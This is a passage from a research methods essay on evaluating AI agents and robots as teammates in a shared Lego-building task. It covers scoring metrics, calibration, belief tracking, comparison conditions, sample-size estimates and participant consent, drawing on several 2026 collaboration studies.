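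Empty belief sets can inflate a score in another way. Suppose researchers check which facts the whole group shares in each of 20 turns, and the group shares none in 14 of them. If two empty lists count as a perfect match, as they seem to have for the Lego group that never finished, an agent that always answers "nothing" scores 14/20 = 0.70. An agent that finds all four shared facts in each of the other six turns, but adds one wrong fact in all 20 turns, averages 0.27, because it scores 0.89 in those six turns and 0 in the 14 empty ones.

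Counting two empty lists as 0 would be no better, because even a perfect agent would then average 0.30. The researchers can avoid both problems by adding up the facts from all 20 turns before calculating the score. The agent that always answers "nothing" then gets 0, the other agent gets 2 × 24 / (44 + 24) = 0.71, and a perfect agent gets 1. They can report separately how often an agent correctly answered that the group shared nothing.

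### Certainty, revision and beliefs about beliefs

An agent is well calibrated if the claims it gives a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. Calibration matters because an agent must decide when to act on a doubt. In the earlier interruption example, a wrong block that would stay on top was worth mentioning only if the agent was more than 78% sure of a misunderstanding. An agent that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time would interrupt when it should keep quiet.

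The Brier score measures errors in probabilities. If p is the probability the agent gives that a person knows a fact, and x is 1 if the person knows it and 0 otherwise, then

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Lower scores are better. In the 27-fact example, there are 81 pairs of a person and a fact, and the person knows the fact in 27 of them. An agent that is certain everyone knows everything scores 54/81 = 0.67. An agent that gives every pair a probability of one-third scores 0.22 and is perfectly calibrated, although it can't tell the directors apart. A useful agent therefore has to score well below 0.22.

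Directors can also be unsure, for instance about the length of a corner block that looks short from their side. The test should let them mark how sure they are and require the agent to predict this. In *conversation forecasting* research, *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (2024) addresses the similar problem of predicting other speakers' uncertain beliefs.

Testing beliefs about beliefs requires carefully chosen questions. For each fact, the test could ask the agent what each director thinks the other two directors and the robot know. That makes nine questions per fact, or 243 for 27 facts. An agent could answer many of them by assuming that everyone knows what everyone else knows. The researchers should choose cases where this assumption fails, such as when Director 1 quietly tells the robot about a block while Director 2 is reading a tablet. Juneja and colleagues used this level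 of reasoning in 109 of their 300 tasks, and went no further because they consider deeper reasoning difficult even for people.

To measure how quickly an agent revises its beliefs, the researchers need evidence that arrives at a known time. Halfway through some sessions, one square on Director 1's tablet could change from green to blue, with a notice to Director 1. The measure would be the time from Director 1's first mention of the blue block until the agent assigns blue a probability above 50%. An agent that changed its mind after every remark would do well on this measure, so the sessions should also include events, such as a block slipping, that should not change the agent's estimate of what is on Director 1's tablet.

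### Two studies of people working with AI

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. A Helper had a picture of a pattern made of four pieces, and a Worker had to recreate it from a set of 24, many of which looked alike. The Helper couldn't see the full set, and the two could communicate only by typing. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the board whenever the Worker sent a message. People and the model each played both roles. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four more that reused the same pieces in new patterns, so the partners could settle on names for the pieces.

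Poelitz and colleagues measured whether the final pattern matched exactly, how many words and turns the pair used, and how the partners referred to the pieces. They used GPT-5.2 to label each message by whether it introduced a reference, asked for clarification, made a correction or accepted what the other had said. They relied on earlier research for evidence that such labels are reliable.

Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, as human pairs had in earlier studies, but they didn't become more accurate with practice. Human pairs also talk more to compensate when they lose the shared view, but the pairs in this study didn't, and they clarified and corrected less. The conversations suggest a reason. When one person asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 answered that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another person told it to rotate a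 piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people asked less over time because the model didn't build on their questions.

When GPT-4.1, as Worker, mentioned the code numbers that its software used to move pieces, such as "ID 10", people started using them too, sometimes from memory. This saved typing but gave them more to remember, and none of the benchmark's six variables measures that extra demand. The variables also leave out what each partner believed, so a correct pattern is only indirect evidence that the two understood each other. And since the study had no all-human pairs, the researchers could compare its results only with those of earlier studies.

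In a second study, *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) recruited 27 people to play a colour-matching game with an agent that ran on the open model GLM-4.6. Players needed an axe or a pickaxe to collect some of the colours, and each started with only one of these tools, so they had to cooperate. Language models searched the transcripts of 77 sessions for five behaviours: taking the partner's perspective, planning around the partner, reflecting on one's own actions, attributing unstated thoughts or feelings to the partner, and asking for clarification.

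The agents showed these behaviours with people as well as with other agents, and most people rated the collaboration highly. But the count measures how often an agent talked like a teammate, not whether it was right about its partner. In sessions between two agents, MiniMax-M2 showed four of the five behaviours much less than the other models, yet it succeeded in 96% of its sessions. Qwen3-Coder asked for clarification and planned around its partner the most, and it succeeded in 50%. The labels were also uncertain, because the researchers could compare the model judges with only one person's annotations, and agreement ranged from fair to substantial after choosing the best judge settings for each behaviour.

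The players' comments are more informative about what it was like to work with the agents. They liked it when agents announced their plans and took the initiative. Some complained that the agents replied slowly, gave too much praise, or worked on their own. The study had no sessions with two people, so it is unclear whether players would have rated a human partner higher or lower.

### Questions, results and costs to people

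The results from Poelitz and colleagues show why counting an agent's clarifying questions isn't enough. A pair may ask few questions because they understand each other or because one of them has given up. A better measure is how much an answer helps. If p₀ is the probability the agent gave to the right placement before asking, and p₁ is the probability after the answer, then

usefulness = log₂(p₁ / p₀)

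VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that when the builder in the Lego recordings asked which block was green, Director 3's answer removed the remaining ambiguity from Director 1's instruction. If a question like this raises the agent's probability for the right placement from 25% to 80%, its usefulness score is log₂(3.2), or about 1.7 bits. A question to a director who can't see the position would usually score about 0, and one that leads the agent to the wrong placement would score below 0. The researchers would also record how long the exchange took. An agent could raise its usefulness score by understating its confidence in the right placement before asking, but this would worsen its Brier score.

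The group should count as successful only if the final structure matches all three pictures, as in the original puzzle. The researchers also need a measure of partial success. *CRAFT* averages the share of blocks with the right colour and position, the overlap between the built and target structures, and the accuracy of the colours in each pile regardless of their order. Scoring each director's wall separately would also be useful, since a robot that follows the most talkative director may finish one wall and neglect the others.

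Poelitz and colleagues didn't measure time, because delays in the model's processing could have affected it. People working with a robot at a table have to wait through those delays, so a test should include them in the total time. It should also report computing time separately, because a faster computer could remove the delays without making the robot any better at understanding people.

A robot might learn every block's position accurately but tire the directors by asking them to repeat themselves 40 times. After each session, the directors should therefore rate how much effort the work took and how frustrating it was, and the researchers should count how often each person had to repeat or correct something. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mixed teams of people and agents, measures how members communicate, intervene and share decisions, as well as whether they complete the task.

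The researchers should compare the robot's share of the talk with that of human builders, rather than with an equal share of 25% for each of the four participants, because a builder may normally talk less than a director. They should also compare each director's share with a human builder and with the robot. If one director says 25% of the words with a human builder and 8% with the robot, the robot may be getting its information from the other two and leaving that director out.

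### Comparison conditions

A low score in the main test could have many causes. Each condition below changes one thing, so the researchers can narrow down the causes.

| Condition | What changes | Fault it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| All views revealed | The robot receives all three pictures | If the robot still fails, trouble with planning or handling blocks |
| Text in place of video | A written account of what the cameras showed replaces the images | Trouble interpreting images |
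| Perfect perception supplied | The robot receives exact block positions, gaze directions, transcripts and speakers' names | Errors and gaps in what the cameras and microphones picked up |
| Scripted partner | Actors play the directors and follow a script | Trouble with one known situation, without the variation between groups |
| All-human team | A person takes the robot's place | Difficulty that comes from the puzzle or the directors, and not from the robot |
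| Belief question before each action | The robot at the table has to say what the directors know before it acts | Failure to use what it knows without a reminder, or confusion that the question causes |

Suppose the robot places 50% of the blocks correctly in the main test, 60% with text in place of video, 75% with perfect perception and 95% with all views revealed. Of the 50 points lost in the main test, interpreting images would account for 10, faulty or missing input for 15, working out the private views for 20, and planning and building for 5. These figures are a rough guide, because faults can interact. In the Weights Task, for example, replacing pronouns with block names improved results when the transcripts were accurate but worsened them when they weren't.

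The written account has to describe what a viewer could see, without interpreting it. In the *MindPower* tests, Zhang and colleagues found that open models did much better, sometimes better than people, when explicit dialogue was available, and concluded that the models reasoned well about beliefs only when language spelled those beliefs out. The account should therefore say "Director 2 is looking at a tablet" rather than "Director 2 missed the move," which tells the robot what it is supposed to infer.

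Covering the cameras in a few sessions is also worthwhile, because a model can receive video without making good use of it. In *Belief Without Behavior*, removing the images made almost no difference to one small open model, MiniCPM-V 4.5, and improved the signals that another, an 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, gave its partner.

Several of these conditions have already proved useful in tests without robots. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, medical cases and negotiations. Each model first worked alone with all the facts, then in a team with a well-behaved scripted teammate, and then in a team with one that caused a problem. Only tasks that a model had solved alone counted towards its team score. GPT-6 Astra solved 238 tasks alone, and scored 97.9% with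 the well-behaved teammate and 76.5% with the difficult one. Across the 18 models, the difference between these two scores ranged from 20 to 47 percentage points.

The tasks most relevant to the Lego puzzle are those where a teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters. On these, Gemini 4 Argon scored 94%, GPT-6 Astra 91% and the small open model gpt-oss-120b 9%. The best models of late 2026 were good at getting a teammate to share such a fact in a written conversation. At a table, a robot would also have to notice who is looking at what, and the person with the fact might answer by pointing.

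Counting only tasks that a model can solve alone excludes most failures caused by lack of ability from the teamwork score. But each model had one attempt at the solo version, so some may have passed by luck and then failed in a team for the same reason they would usually have failed alone. A robot should have to build several structures alone, with all three pictures, before it joins a group.

With scripted partners, the script also determines what each director believes, so the researchers know the right answers without pausing the session. Wu and colleagues' scripted teammate chose among fixed lines based on how language models had classified the tested model's last message. Two people who classified a sample of 40 messages agreed with the models on 82.5% of them, so the teammate probably gave the wrong line occasionally. A script can also make people talk unnaturally, as it did in some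 Director Task experiments, so this condition can't replace the sessions with real directors.

In the all-human teams, the person who builds should answer the same questions that the robot answers about the directors' knowledge. People often misjudge what a partner knows, so a robot that is only as accurate as the human builder may still be doing as well as the conversation allows.

The belief question in the last condition goes to the robot that is about to act, rather than to a copy that is then deleted. Half of these sessions would include the question, because asking has helped models in one Director Task and misled them in another. The robot's answers may also depend on what else it has to do. In Zhang and colleagues' Director Task, the models were right about what the director could see 71.3% of the time when that was the only question, and 63.9% when they also had to choose a block.

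### New partners and uneven groups

A robot that works well with the people who built it may fail with anyone else. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026) studies agents that give or follow directions through a building. Its human evaluation had ten participants, all from the researchers' own group, who each did 20 to 30 episodes and rated how helpful the agent was. This is reasonable for finding faults early, but colleagues may know what the system can do and how to phrase things for it. A test of a teammate needs people from outside the group that built the robot, including some who speak the task's language as a second language, and the robot should start each session with no memory of earlier groups.

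An agent can score well on average and still serve some partners badly. *CollabBench* (2026) tests agents with fifteen player profiles and reports how much the results vary between them. For the Lego test, researchers could also report the results of the worst-performing fifth of groups.

Some of the variation comes from the agent itself. Gemini Flash completed 70% of Juneja and colleagues' standard tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 22.5% all three times. People can't repeat a puzzle as if they had never seen it, so the researchers could instead play the same recording to an agent three times and compare its beliefs about the directors after each turn. This would show how consistent its inferences are, but not how consistently it acts, because the people in a recording can't respond to it. The researchers should also test each agent on some targets and scripts they have never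 published, in case its developers have tuned it to the public ones. Wu and colleagues likewise withheld 80 of their tasks.

The number of groups is likely to be the biggest practical problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d seconds at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

groups in each condition, where σ is the standard deviation of the groups' times. In the Lego recordings of Zhu and colleagues, σ was 190 seconds for the nine successful groups. A study would then need about 40 groups per condition to detect a difference of two minutes. With the failed group included, σ was 903 seconds, and the number rises to about 890.

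The study should include failed groups, because a good teammate could help them most, and should stop every group at 20 minutes. If the failed group had stopped then, σ would have been about 304 seconds, and the study would need about 100 groups per condition, or 200 to compare two conditions. If every group instead worked under both conditions, with a different target each time, about 50 groups would be enough in total, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each group's two times. Half the groups would have to start with each condition, because people get better with practice. These estimates depend on the times of only ten groups, so a pilot study should come first.

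A long session doesn't make up for a small number of groups. Three people may produce hundreds of utterances and dozens of moves, but all of them depend on how well the three get on with each other and with the robot. Researchers should therefore calculate margins of error using the group as the unit, not the turn.

### Consent to being recorded and modelled

Zhu and colleagues had approval from two university ethics boards, and their participants agreed to the recording. The researchers were also able to keep the video and audio away from the language models, but a live robot needs video and audio of people as they talk. If its model runs on a company's servers, the robot may send their faces and voices to that company. Running the model on a computer in the laboratory would avoid this, but would rule out many of the most capable models.

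The robot's belief record lists what each director doesn't know, has misunderstood or seems unsure of, and a manager or teacher might read it as an assessment of the person. Someone may be happy to be filmed but not to have a machine keep this record. Researchers should therefore ask for separate permission to record the session, to model each person's beliefs, and to keep or reuse the data, including for training. They should also let people see what the robot recorded about them. Consent is less reliable when the participants are colleagues or students, since it can be hard to say no to someone who works with you or grades you.

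People may speak differently if they know that a robot is tracking what they understand. The all-human teams should receive the same explanation and have the same cameras in the room, so that this change isn't mistaken for an effect of the robot.

Withdrawing from a study is harder when participants work in groups. If one director later asks the researchers to delete the data, removing that person's words may make the session useless, because they are also the evidence for what the other two learned. The researchers should explain beforehand whether they would delete the whole session or only that person's part, and should recruit enough groups to be able to lose a few.
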